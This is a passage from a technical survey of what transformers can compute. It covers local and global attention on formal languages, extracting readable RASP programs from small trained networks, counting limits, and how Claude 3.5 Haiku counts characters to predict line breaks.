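The table shows results without position encodings. Each figure is the greatest length up to which the best of 15 runs made no errors, so 500 is a perfect result and 0 means even the best run made errors at the shortest test length. The numbers in the headings are window sizes.

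| Strings that | Local 1 | Local 2 | Local 4 | Mixed 1 | Mixed 2 | Mixed 4 | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| end with a | 500 | 42 | 172 | 500 | 334 | 85 | 74 |
| end with ab | 500 | 42 | 107 | 500 | 236 | 75 | 64 |
| start with a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| contain an a before a b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| contain ab as neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 73 | 85 |
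| repeat ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 132 |
| nest brackets up to two deep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 126 | 174 | 104 | 320 |
| match {a, b, d}\*a{c, d}\* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 114 | 455 | 84 | 100 |

The pattern fits the theorems. With a window of one, local heads succeeded only on the endings, and the mixture succeeded on all six languages that P and Y can define. Global heads succeeded only on the two languages that need P alone. No model was perfect on the last two languages. The mixture's success with a window of one didn't depend on a lucky run, since it averaged at least 99.7 percent accuracy on each of the six languages over all 15 runs.

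Wider windows gave less regular results. A mixture with a window of two or four failed on the endings, as the theory predicts, but could still learn to recognise repeated ab. The test on repeated ab may have been easier than recognising the language itself. The later experiments follow the setup of the 2025 ones, in which Li and Cotterell made each incorrect string by flipping one letter of a correct string. Every incorrect string therefore contains aa or bb, so a model never has to check the last letter.

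Position encodings had mixed effects. With RoPE, local heads with windows of two and four recognised both endings perfectly, and the mixture with a window of four learned to find an a directly followed by a b. But the mixture with a window of one got worse, and its best run on that task was perfect only up to length 355. Sinusoidal encodings helped wider windows less and usually lowered accuracy. Neither encoding let global heads replace local ones. With RoPE, the best global model was perfect only up to length 51 on strings that end with a.

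With RoPE, five layers of local heads with a window of four scored 100 percent on brackets nested up to two deep, at every length up to 500. These layers can use only the last 20 tokens, so the model could not have detected a mistake near the start of a long string. The last 20 tokens of the test strings must therefore have been enough to determine the answer. Without position encodings, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 94.7 to 99.6 percent as the reach of the local heads grew from 5 to 10 to 20 tokens, which supports this explanation. A perfect score on this test is therefore no evidence that a model has learned the language.

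### A small test on ordinary text

Li and Cotterell also trained language models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million words. The models had the same dimensions as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and differed only in their attention and position encodings. The local windows ranged from 1 to 256 tokens.

The mixture of local and global heads with a window of one did best with all three position encodings tested. Compared with global heads alone, it reduced perplexity by 69.7 with learned absolute vectors, 15.2 with RoPE and 11.5 with sinusoidal encodings. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Widening the window generally made the mixture worse, until it was no better than global heads alone.

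Models with only local heads sometimes beat models with only global heads, perhaps because most of what a model can learn from so little text concerns nearby words. With learned position vectors, the local-only models did better with small windows, but with the other two encodings they did better with larger ones. Larger windows may have helped there because small windows need more layers to reach distant tokens. Even 12 layers of 1-local heads can use only the current token and the 12 before it.

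These results are weak evidence about large language models. A model of this size has over 100 million parameters, far more than two million words can determine, so any built-in restriction that suits the text may help it. A 1-local head supplies the previous word from the start of training, whereas a global head has to learn to find it. With more text, global heads might learn this well enough that the advantage shrinks or disappears. The theory suggests instead that the mixture does better because it can compute more, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Li and Cotterell describe it as a sanity check and warn that larger models, longer training or broader data could change the results.

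Tests of other architectures gave mixed results. In *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a one-billion-parameter transformer combining windowed and full attention beat an ordinary transformer on tasks with short texts but did worse on RULER, a test of long texts. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) reports that shorter windows helped models find information in texts longer than those they were trained on, but these models relied on recurrent layers rather than global heads to carry information over long distances. Neither study tested the theory's main practical prediction, that a window of exactly one is best, and production models with windowed layers use far wider windows.

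### What fixed precision leaves out

Under the fixed-precision assumption, a global head can detect whether a token is present, or whether it appears at least five times, but it can't count without limit. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that this restriction depends on where the network rounds numbers. If it rounds inside attention, global heads are limited to P. If it rounds only outside attention, they can attend equally to every token in a string of any length, which makes it possible to compare counts of any size.

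Real computers do round inside attention, but only extremely long strings reach the limit in the proof. In the 32-bit arithmetic of Li and Cotterell's experiments, a head can spread its attention equally over more than 10³⁷ tokens before the weights round to zero. Neighbouring proportions become hard to tell apart on shorter strings than that. The small transformer that Grant and colleagues studied could therefore count to 20 by comparing the numbers of two kinds of token, although P cannot define that comparison for strings of every length.

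The theorems alone don't explain why global heads failed on strings of at most 500 tokens. In the 2025 experiments, the best transformer with only global heads scored 83.3 percent at recognising a run of a's followed by equally many b's. At these lengths, 32-bit attention is precise enough to compare the two counts, so the failure must come from the weights the model learned. An LSTM had at least one perfect run on each of the study's 12 languages, including this one and parity. The best transformer scored 52.1 percent on parity.

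The LSTM's success also fits the theory of recurrent networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues explain that a recurrent network with fixed precision can recognise any language that a finite automaton can, including parity and nested brackets with a depth limit. Transformers with fixed precision recognise fewer languages, but a recurrent network would have to be exponentially larger to recognise some of them. The proof uses heads that select a single position, taking the leftmost or rightmost if several match equally well. Unlike the averaging heads in Li and Cotterell's theorems, a head that takes the rightmost match can find the most recent token of a given kind.

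Perfect results up to length 500 don't guarantee success on longer strings either. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues consider an ideal learner that sees the correct label for every string up to some length, and ask how large that length must be to determine the right answers for all longer strings. If the network rounds inside attention, the required length can grow exponentially with the network's size. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise strings with at least 2^p a's, so it rejects every string shorter than 2^p. Without rounding inside attention, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the network's size, even for two-layer networks.

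The bracket results suggest that some global heads did count. For nested brackets, the best model with only global heads was perfect up to length 320. P cannot define this language, but comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets can, and that comparison needs only global heads. The experiments measured only the models' answers, so they don't show whether this model was counting. Li and Cotterell write that mixtures generalised best on the two languages beyond P and Y. On nested brackets, the mixture with a window of one averaged 89.7 percent accuracy, against 66.7 for global heads alone. But local heads with a window of four averaged 98.4 percent, and no mixture was perfect beyond length 174.

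## Programs extracted from small trained transformers

Accuracy alone can't show whether Li and Cotterell's transformers with only global heads recognised nested brackets by counting. A more direct check is to rewrite a trained network's weights as a program a person can read. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues developed a method for this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) and applied it to small transformers, each trained on a single task.

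### Select, aggregate and element-wise operations

RASP is a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 so that its instructions match the steps a transformer can take. Huang and colleagues call their version D-RASP, for "decompiled RASP". Each D-RASP program starts with two variables. At each position, `token` holds the token's identity and `pos` holds the position's number, both written as a list of zeros with a single 1. If the alphabet is BOS, a and b, for example, `token` is (0, 1, 0) wherever there is an a.

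The select operation gives a score to each pair of positions:

score(i, j) = q(i)ᵀ A k(j)

Here q is a variable at the current position i, k is a variable at the same or an earlier position j, and A is a table of numbers. If q and k are both `token` and A has large entries only on its diagonal, the score is high where the two tokens are the same. If both are `pos` and the large entries lie one step off the diagonal, the score is high at the preceding position.

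The aggregate operation adds up one or more sets of scores, applies the softmax and takes the weighted average of a variable. With no scores, the attention is uniform. An element-wise operation applies a function to the variables at one position, as a feed-forward layer does. A project instruction turns variables into scores for the next token.

### From weights to a short program

An exact translation is possible because the residual stream is a sum. At the input, the vector at each position is E·token + P·pos, where E holds the token embeddings and P the position embeddings. An attention score in the first layer multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a select operation. The table for the token-with-token term is EᵀQᵀKE, where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices.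 A person can read this table because it has one row and one column per token, whereas the individual numbers in a residual stream are rarely readable.

The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of tokens and an average of positions. Repeating this at every layer gives one variable for each route that information can take through the network. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program has exactly the same outputs as the network, provided that layer normalisation behaves like multiplication by a constant. Layer normalisation rescales the vector at each position according to its spread.

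The full program is usually far too long to read. In a network with four heads per layer, every variable produces four more at each layer, and splitting the feed-forward layer into one function per variable doubles the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000 after four layers. Each head in the fourth layer needs a select operation for every pair of the 2,000 variables that reach it, so the four heads need 16 million. The whole four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network with four heads.

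Huang and colleagues shorten the program with causal interventions. They replace part of the computation with a constant, chosen to disturb the output as little as possible, and keep the part only if the predictions get worse without it. Trainable gates select which connections to keep, all at once. Training penalises each connection kept and any departure from the original output. The procedure first prunes connections between whole heads and layers, then expands only the remaining connections into separate routes, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines. During pruning, it also replaces each layer normalisation with a fixed scaling.

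The last step replaces the remaining tables and functions, where possible, with simple ones from a prepared library, such as "same token" or "previous position". This worked for 34 percent of select operations, 30 percent of projections and 19 percent of element-wise operations. The rest stay in the program as learned tables or functions, and a person has to interpret them.

A program succeeds if it agrees with the network on at least 90 percent of test strings of up to 150 tokens. To agree on a string, it must make the same prediction as the network at every position that was scored in training. Because the program is compared with the network's own output, a faithful program also reproduces the network's mistakes.

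### Finding the most frequent character

In this task, the network reads BOS, a string of letters and a separator, SEP, and must name the letter that occurred most often. The extracted program has three lines:

shares = uniform average of `token`

scores = shares of the ordinary letters

prediction = softmax(scores)

For BOS a b a SEP, a makes up 2/5 of the tokens and b makes up 1/5, so the program outputs a. Pruning produced equivalent three-line programs from a one-layer network and from the four-layer network whose full translation had 16,201,616 lines.

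### Copying distinct tokens

When every token in the string to be copied is different, the extracted copying program performs induction, using one select operation for the local step and one for the match. Given 14 23 6 9 SEP 14 23, the program finds the position after the first 23 and outputs the token there, 6. Special entries in the tables make it start with the right token after SEP, and a constant bias toward EOS ends the copy when the program retrieves no other token.

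A harder version of the task allows tokens to repeat but no pair of adjacent tokens, so the network has to match two tokens at once. Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from the same training run. After 3,300 training steps, the network retrieved the tokens one and two positions back, scored each match separately and added the scores, so the position where both matched scored highest. By the end of training, its feed-forward layer combined the current token and the two before it into a single variable, with an entry for every possible triple, and a later head matched triples. The mechanism changed between these two points even though accuracy on strings of 101 to 150 tokens was above 99 percent at both.

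Both programs combine local steps with a global match. Other heads attend to the whole sequence but weight its positions unequally. In the program for sorting a list of numbers, a single head gives the most weight to the smallest number larger than the current one, wherever that number is in the list.

### Brackets nested up to four deep

In the bracket task, a again opens a bracket and b closes it. The network reads only valid strings, and at every position it must mark all the tokens that could come next, including EOS. The network in this example had one layer with two heads, and its program again starts with a uniform average of `token`. The feed-forward layer then decides which tokens to allow. No function in the library matched it, so Huang and colleagues inferred its rule from sample inputs and outputs:

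allow a if share(a) − share(b) < 4·share(BOS)

allow b if share(a) > share(b)

allow EOS if share(a) = share(b)

The share of BOS is again the weight of one token, so four times that share represents four open brackets at any string length. The table shows the rule applied to BOS a a b.

| Token just read | Share of BOS | Share of a | Share of b | a minus b | Limit (4 × BOS) | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
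| BOS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | a, EOS |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | a, b |
| a | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | a, b |
| b | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | a, b |

At the last token, the difference of 1/4 equals the share of BOS, so one bracket is still open. After a a a a, the difference and the limit would both be 4/5, so the program would not allow another a.

The program uses no local step and no position information. Its output matched the network's on 99 percent of strings, which is good evidence that one global head and a threshold are enough to handle nested brackets at these lengths.

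### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 tokens. They counted a network as generalising if it scored at least 90 percent on strings of 101 to 150 tokens. The table gives the results for the best network on each task.

| Tasks | Generalised | Generalised and yielded a program | Did not generalise | Did not generalise but yielded a program |
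|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens.

For each task, Huang and colleagues tried 108 combinations of depth, width, number of heads and training settings, then kept the network that generalised best. The results therefore describe successful transformers, and an ordinary training run may turn out differently. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks per task with different random seeds. All ten generalised on finding the most frequent character and gave the same program, but only one in ten generalised on a task that required counting up from one number to another.

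The seed experiment also produced exceptions to the pattern in the table. One task interleaves three strings of bits and asks for the more common bit in each. Two of the ten networks trained on it yielded programs, though none generalised. On copying in reverse, nine networks yielded programs but only eight generalised. At least three networks therefore yielded a program without generalising, although the link between the two is still strong.

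Among the formal languages on which the networks generalised, extraction failed for five, each time because of the condition on layer normalisation. Those networks scored 100 percent on the longest strings, but their predictions changed too much when a fixed scaling replaced the normalisation. One of them handled brackets nested up to three deep, although extraction worked for depths two and four. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a simple algorithm, since the algorithm may use the normalisation.

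This makes the failures among networks that didn't generalise harder to interpret, because extraction from them failed at the same step. Huang and colleagues checked this further by leaving the original normalisation in place, and most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. They also took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest strings, and required the programs to match them only up to length 50. Three yielded programs. For the other three, agreement stayed near zero, so these networks seem to solve even short strings in a way that can't be written as a short D-RASP program.

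### C-RASP and the length-generalisation conjecture

Huang and colleagues expected generalising networks to contain short programs because of a 2024 conjecture by Zhou and colleagues. According to the conjecture, transformers are likely to generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a simple program in a restricted form of RASP can solve. The conjecture was unproven, and the restricted language was not fully defined, so nobody could show that a task lay outside it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, using C-RASP, the counting language that Yang and Chiang had introduced.

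At each position, a C-RASP program computes statements, which are true or false, and counts, which are whole numbers. It can test which token is at the position, count how many positions so far satisfy a statement, add and subtract counts, and compare them. It accepts a string if its last statement is true at the last position. Brackets nested up to two deep need only a few lines:

depth(i) = number of a's up to i − number of b's up to i

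bad(i) = depth(i) < 0 or depth(i) > 2

accept(i) = depth(i) = 0 and the number of bad positions up to i is 0

For aabb, the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 0 and the program accepts. For abba, it runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The string ends at depth 0, but the depth is negative at the third position, so the program rejects it.

Huang and colleagues (2024) add two kinds of position information to this language. One is a local relation, which limits a count to positions at a fixed short distance from the current position i. For example, counting the a's at position i − 1 gives 1 if the preceding token is an a and 0 otherwise. A program can combine this local count with an ordinary count over the whole string to find ab anywhere, much as Li and Cotterell's mixed transformers do with a local and a global head.

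A periodic relation is true at regular intervals, such as every second position. It lets a program check whether a run of a's has even length, which plain C-RASP can't do. Some of the networks in the 2026 study used position this way. The program for even runs of a's compares the position of BOS with the current position, and one program for the interleaved bits attends to every third position. Periodic relations don't help with parity in general, because the symbols to be counted can appear anywhere.

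The main theorem concerns an idealised learner that receives the correct outputs for all strings up to length n/2 and selects the simplest transformer that fits them and can read strings up to length n. "Simplest" means few layers and heads, small weights, low precision and little position-based attention between distant tokens. If a C-RASP program with local and periodic relations can solve the task, then for every large enough n the selected transformer is correct up to length n. The simplicity requirement leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each incorrect one fails at some length, so once the training strings are long enough to include a failure of each, only correct algorithms remain. If the program uses no position information, the guarantee also holds for transformers without position encodings.

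The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens or cover ordinary training, but it predicted the behaviour of trained networks well. Huang and colleagues (2024) found programs for 13 of the 17 formal languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 tokens generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 and failed on the other four. LSTMs had done well on all 17 in earlier work.

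Some tasks provably have no program because these programs carry so little information forward. Suppose a string has two halves of N tokens each. The program processes the second half using only a fixed number of totals from the first, and each total takes about log₂N bits, or 10 bits for a thousand tokens. Copying an arbitrary string of a thousand bits requires carrying forward all thousand bits. The same argument rules out adding long numbers.

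Copying distinct tokens doesn't quite fit this framework, because a longer string of distinct tokens needs a larger alphabet. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet and that an extension, C\*-RASP, removes this restriction. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that programs in the extended language generalise without position encodings only if they use no local relations and no offsets when matching tokens. Otherwise the guarantee requires absolute position encodings, as it does for induction, which needs an offset of one.

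One result from the 2026 study seems to contradict the theory. The best network scored 100 percent, at lengths of 101 to 150, on the language of strings over 0, 1 and 2 in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. C-RASP can't express this language, because totals don't show which symbol came last. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this limit to explain why transformers keep making occasional errors on flip-flop tasks, which ask for the most recently stored bit. Transformers also failed on such a language in the 2024 experiments. Huang and colleagues suggest that the 2026 test strings were not hard enough, since they had not designed any to be especially difficult. The network was one of the five generalising networks from which they could not extract a program.

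### Why the bracket results don't conflict

Li and Cotterell proved that even a transformer with both local and global heads can't recognise brackets nested two deep. Yet the counting program above does recognise them, and a trained one-layer transformer handled them perfectly up to length 150. The proof and the program make different assumptions about rounding.

In Li and Cotterell's theory, a head that spreads its attention too widely outputs zero. Huang and colleagues (2024) round the attention scores but not the weights obtained by dividing them by their total, so a uniform average stays exact at any length. The 2026 paper proves that D-RASP programs define exactly the same functions as C-RASP if they round each average downwards, don't use `pos`, and have attention weights with rational ratios. Rounding downwards preserves the sign of a difference between two counts. If a string of a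 thousand tokens has one more b than a, the average is −1/1000, which rounds to a negative number rather than zero, so the program can still detect that there are too many b's.

The experiments also differed in what they asked of the networks.

| | Li and Cotterell | Huang and colleagues (2024 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer required | Yes or no at EOS | All allowed next tokens at every position |
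| Strings | Valid and invalid | Valid only |
| Training lengths | Up to 40 | Up to 50 |
| Longest test strings | 500 | 150 |

Marking the allowed tokens at each position gives a network more guidance than a yes-or-no label, which provides one bit for the whole string. With brackets up to two deep, the allowed tokens are a or EOS at depth 0, a or b at depth 1, and only b at depth 2, so the marks reveal the current depth at every position of every training string. With yes-or-no labels, a network that counts must also track whether any earlier position broke a rule, which takes a second round of counting in the C-RASP program. Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on yes-or-no labels, making the invalid strings by slightly changing valid ones, and found that the networks still learned shortcuts on the bracket languages.

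Predicting the allowed tokens is also an easier test because the network never has to reject anything. After the invalid string ba, the depth-four rule would allow EOS, since the shares of a and b are equal. A recogniser built from that rule would have to check that each token was in the set allowed just before it.

At comparable lengths, the experiments agree fairly well. Li and Cotterell's best global-only network made no errors on depth-two brackets up to length 320, and neither the 2024 nor the 2026 experiments tested strings that long. Their proof concerns strings of every length, so success at 150 or 320 tokens doesn't contradict it.

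### How width and vocabulary limit counting

A network can use a histogram only if it can tell the entries apart. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a single layer with a uniform head can count perfectly if its vectors have at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, because each token then gets its own direction. The most-frequent-character programs came from networks of this kind, with vectors of 256 numbers for 26 letters.

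In a narrower network, different histograms can produce the same average vector. Suppose four letters share a space of two dimensions, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0) and d = (0, −1). The strings a c a and b d a both average to (1/3, 0) and both end in a, so no feed-forward layer can output a count of two a's for the first and one for the second. Yehudai and colleagues show that once the vocabulary is at least twice the width, the error on some strings of length n grows at least as fast as √n, whatever the embeddings.

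Behrens and colleagues call the histogram method inventory-based counting, because the feed-forward layer needs a unit for every letter in the alphabet. In relation-based counting, attention instead compares the current token with the others, as in their models with a BOS token. This comparison also helps when embeddings overlap, because a sharp softmax can suppress the weight on tokens that are similar but not identical. In theory, the embedding width therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the alphabet size. Counts are whole numbers, so interference causes an error only when it pushes the result closer to a different whole number. In trained models without a softmax, Behrens and colleagues found that narrow embeddings tended to make the count too high.

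Relation-based counting works for one letter at a time, so finding the highest count of any letter is harder. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can do this only if width × heads × bits of precision grows in proportion to the vocabulary size or the string length, whichever is smaller. For example, the first half of a string might list one set of tokens and the second half another, with no repeats within either half. The highest count is then 2 if the sets overlap and 1 if they don't. To tell which, attention has to pass on enough information about the first set to check it against the second, but a single layer can pass on only a limited number of bits.

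Deeper networks can spread this information over many positions, so the argument doesn't apply to them. For these, Yehudai and colleagues prove instead that the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input must grow at least in proportion to

√n · m^(1/d)

for strings of length n, a vocabulary of m and a width of d. The vocabulary term matters much less in a large language model than in a very narrow network. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it is about 1.003. Still, Yehudai and colleagues report that Gemini and Gemma models counted well when strings contained only two symbols and got worse as the vocabulary grew, regardless of the length of the text. The bound by itself does not explain that decline.

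### Do several heads share the counting?

A short extracted program identifies a part of the network that is sufficient for the task. The rest of the network may duplicate this work, and pruning would remove the duplicates. For example, the ten networks trained to find the most frequent character had seven different sets of connections among them after pruning, but all ten reduced to the same program.

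In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that duplicated each other's work in a one-layer transformer with 16 heads and no feed-forward layer. The model read a string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign, then had to output 4 if there were more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, followed by an end-of-sequence token. The training strings had up to 100 of each symbol, and the test strings had between 151 and 200 each of 0s and 1s.

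Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each head's output to test whether that head alone carried enough information to give the right answer. The classifier was over 98 percent accurate for about half the heads and little better than guessing for about 40 percent. But when they left only one head on at a time and used the network's own output layer, accuracy was 50 percent for all but one of the heads. The fitted classifier needed only three or four heads, whereas the network itself needed most of them.

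The heads duplicate the counting, but the output layer needs their combined output. Most heads push the answer strongly towards 4 or towards 5 regardless of the string, and these biases cancel only when the network adds many heads together. Zsámboki and colleagues trace the biases to the need to also produce EOS after the answer. Switching off heads one at a time could wrongly suggest that each contributes a different part of the count.

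The successful heads gave about equal attention to 0s and 1s and less than a tenth as much to 2s, but equal attention was not necessary. When Zsámboki and colleagues removed all attention to 2s and varied the balance between 0s and 1s, every head's output was almost perfectly informative as long as neither symbol got more than about ten times the weight of the other. A classifier can still compare the two counts when the weights are unequal. For example, if each 0 gets twice the weight of each 1, the 0s always get two-thirds of the combined weight in a string with equal numbers of each, so the classifier can put its threshold there.

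The programs that Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted from the bracket networks at depths two and twelve also gave unequal attention to opening and closing brackets, and later steps compensated. Someone looking only at the attention pattern might not recognise a bracket counter. Wen, Li and colleagues warned about this in a 2023 study of transformers trained on bracket languages. According to Zsámboki and colleagues, the study showed in theory and in experiments that a two-layer transformer can learn these languages in many ways, because its second attention layer has to meet only a mild condition. Wen and colleagues also found that unbalanced attention may eventually cause errors on longer strings when there is no limit on length. Huang and colleagues' depth-two network made no errors on strings up to length 150.

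## Counting characters to break lines in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The transformers that yielded short programs each learned a single task, and in several of them one uniform head did all the counting. A large language model learns many skills at once, and it may have to count something other than tokens. For example, to predict where a line ends in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, the model has to count characters, but its input tokens aren't labeled with their length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, does this using many attention heads together.

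### What a line break depends on

Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within k characters, for k = 15, 20, ..., 150. One of their examples is the opening of the Gettysburg Address at k = 40. In the table, the space needed for each next word includes the blank before it.

| Line | Characters | Left out of 40 | Next word needs |
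|---|---|---|---|
| Four score and seven years ago our | 34 | 6 | 8 (fathers) |
| fathers brought forth on this continent, | 40 | 0 | 2 (a) |
| a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and | 39 | 1 | 10 (dedicated) |
| dedicated to the proposition that all | 37 | 3 | 4 (men) |

The last decision depends on a single character. The text also never states the width, so the model must infer it from earlier lines. The first line shows that the width is between 34 and 41, because "fathers" would have brought the line to 42. The second line narrows this to 40 or 41, and the fourth rules out 41. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how closely the model follows this reasoning, but by the third line the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

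Their main test case is a prompt with a limit of 50 characters. The current line has reached 42, and the next word would be "aluminum." To predict the newline, the model uses a chain of quantities:

| Quantity | Value here | Where the model holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each token | Varies | Token embeddings |
| Characters so far | 42 | Current token, from the first layers |
| Line width | About 50 | Earlier newline tokens |
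| Characters remaining | 8 | Current token, about a third of the way through the layers |
| Space the next word needs | 10 | Current token, in late layers |

### Counting from the last newline

A single attention head could in principle count characters exactly. In a construction that Gurnee and colleagues describe, the head uses the last newline as an attention sink and gives a fixed weight α to each token after it. After j tokens, the newline keeps a weight of 1 − αj. If the newline's value is zero and every other token's value is its length, the head's output is

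o = Σ α·length(m), summing over the tokens m since the newline

which is α times the number of characters so far. With α = 1/50, the first line of the Gettysburg Address gives 34/50, or 0.68. Unlike in uniform attention, the weight on each token stays fixed as the line gets longer, because the newline takes up whatever attention is left over. The head runs out of attention after 1/α tokens, which is 50 in this example.

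The trained heads are cruder. Each of the important counting heads in the first layer keeps its attention on the last newline for some number of tokens, s. After that, it spreads its attention over a window of up to r recent tokens. The position of the attention gives a rough estimate of the line's length so far:

attention on the newline: about s × μ characters

no attention on the newline: about (s + r) × μ characters

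where μ is the typical length of a token, about 4 characters. The head then corrects the estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than usual.

Gurnee and colleagues describe one of these heads, L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0, the first layer), in detail. It attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to roughly the last four to eight tokens. The table shows which character counts its output makes more likely.

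| Tokens since the newline | Where L0H1 attends | Counts favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 4 | The newline | 5–20 |
| About 4 to 8 | Partly the newline, partly recent tokens | A blend of the rows above and below |
| More than about 8, of typical length | Recent tokens | About 40 |
| More than about 8, mostly under 4 characters | Recent tokens | 10–35 |
| More than about 8, mostly 5 characters or longer | Recent tokens | Above 40 |

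The figure of 40 comes from eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. With s = 4 and r = 4, the formula gives 32 if μ = 4, and 36 if μ is 4.5, which is about the average token length in these texts. All these values are therefore approximate.

A line of eight tokens has 24 characters if the tokens average three characters each, and 48 if they average six. The attention pattern alone gives an estimate of 40 in both cases, and the correction then lowers it for the first line and raises it for the second.

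L0H1 is much less useful further along the line. After 25 typical tokens, the line has about 112 characters, but the newline is well outside the head's window, so its output is about the same as it was after eight tokens. Other heads attend to the newline for longer. If a second head did so for 16 tokens, then at the twelfth token it would still be attending to the newline, while L0H1 would not. Together, their outputs would show that the line so far is between about 8 and 16 tokens long, or 36 and 72 characters, which is a narrower range than either head could give alone.

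These heads cover different stretches of the line, whereas the heads in the toy model that Zsámboki and colleagues studied largely duplicated one another's count. L0H1 has learned to attend locally, but it finds the newline by content. The absence of a newline from its range also shows that the line is already longer than the range.

### From five heads to eleven

Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes, one for each possible count, and took the count whose probe responded most strongly to the heads' combined output. With the five most important first-layer heads, this estimate had an R² of 0.93, meaning it accounted for 93% of the variation in the true count. Using 11 heads across the first two layers raised R² to 0.97. If both figures refer to the same text, the typical error fell by about a third, since √(0.03/0.07) is about 0.65.

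The second-layer heads also respond to the lengths of the tokens they attend to. They combine this information with the first layer's estimates of the character count at each position to produce a more precise estimate.

Probes trained on the residual stream after the second layer still had a typical error of five characters, too large for a decision like the one about "men". The representation of the character count becomes more precise over at least the next two layers.

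Gurnee and colleagues focused on attention because it affected the count about four times as much as the feed-forward layers did. Their account of how the model builds the count therefore leaves out the feed-forward layers' smaller contribution.

### Why the count lies on a curve

After the second layer, a linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. This doesn't show that the model stores the count as a single number along a straight line, because the probe only needs a direction in which the count generally rises, and such a direction can exist even if the points lie on a curve.

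Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same character count. The 150 averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation among them, and in the first three the curve looks like a helix. Gurnee and colleagues call the curve a manifold, which here means a smooth curve on which each point corresponds to a count.

They had found the curve through ten features, which are directions in the model's activations that an automatic method had picked out. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two or three are active at once. The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the model represents large counts more coarsely than small ones.

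A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts apart. If neighbouring counts need a gap of δ to stand out from noise, counts 1 and 150 must be 149δ apart. Layer normalisation makes this worse because it removes most differences in vector length. On a curve, the vectors can have about the same length and differ in direction.

A straight line would also make it hard to compare the count with the line width. If the query and key were single numbers, a count of 48 would have an attention score of 48 × 50 = 2,400 against a width of 50 and 48 × 150 = 7,200 against a width of 150. The score would keep rising with the width instead of peaking at the width the line is about to reach.

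A circle solves this problem. Suppose the count i is at angle θi on a circle and the width w is at angle θw. Their product is then

cos(θ(i − w))

which is largest when i and w are equal. If the head first rotates the count forward by ε characters, the peak moves to w = i + ε, just before the line is full. Rotary encoding uses the same algebra.

A single circle compares two counts only imprecisely. The table shows the similarity between two counts, first with one circle that makes a full turn every 150 characters, then with two more circles that turn two and three times as fast, for six dimensions in all.

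| Difference between counts | One circle | Average over three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The extra circles make the peak narrower, but the similarity no longer falls steadily. It drops below zero at a difference of 30 and has risen again by 50. Gurnee and colleagues found such ripples, which they call ringing, in the model's average vectors, in their probes and in the ten features. They show that ringing arises whenever a narrow peak has to fit into a few dimensions. The model's curve is close to a combination of circles like these but not identical, partly because the spacing is coarser at large counts.

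The curve also explains why the model needs several heads to build the count. A head's output is a weighted average of its inputs after a linear transformation, so one head cannot turn a straight arrangement into a curve. The outputs of each first-layer head lie almost along a line. These lines point in different directions, and the heads take effect at different distances from the newline, so the sum of their outputs traces a curve. Second-layer heads receive inputs that are already curved.

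### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token holds the length, in characters, of the line it ends. The model computes this much as it computes the current character count, but with partly different heads. The heads that attend to the last newline probably need some adjustment when the current token is itself a newline.

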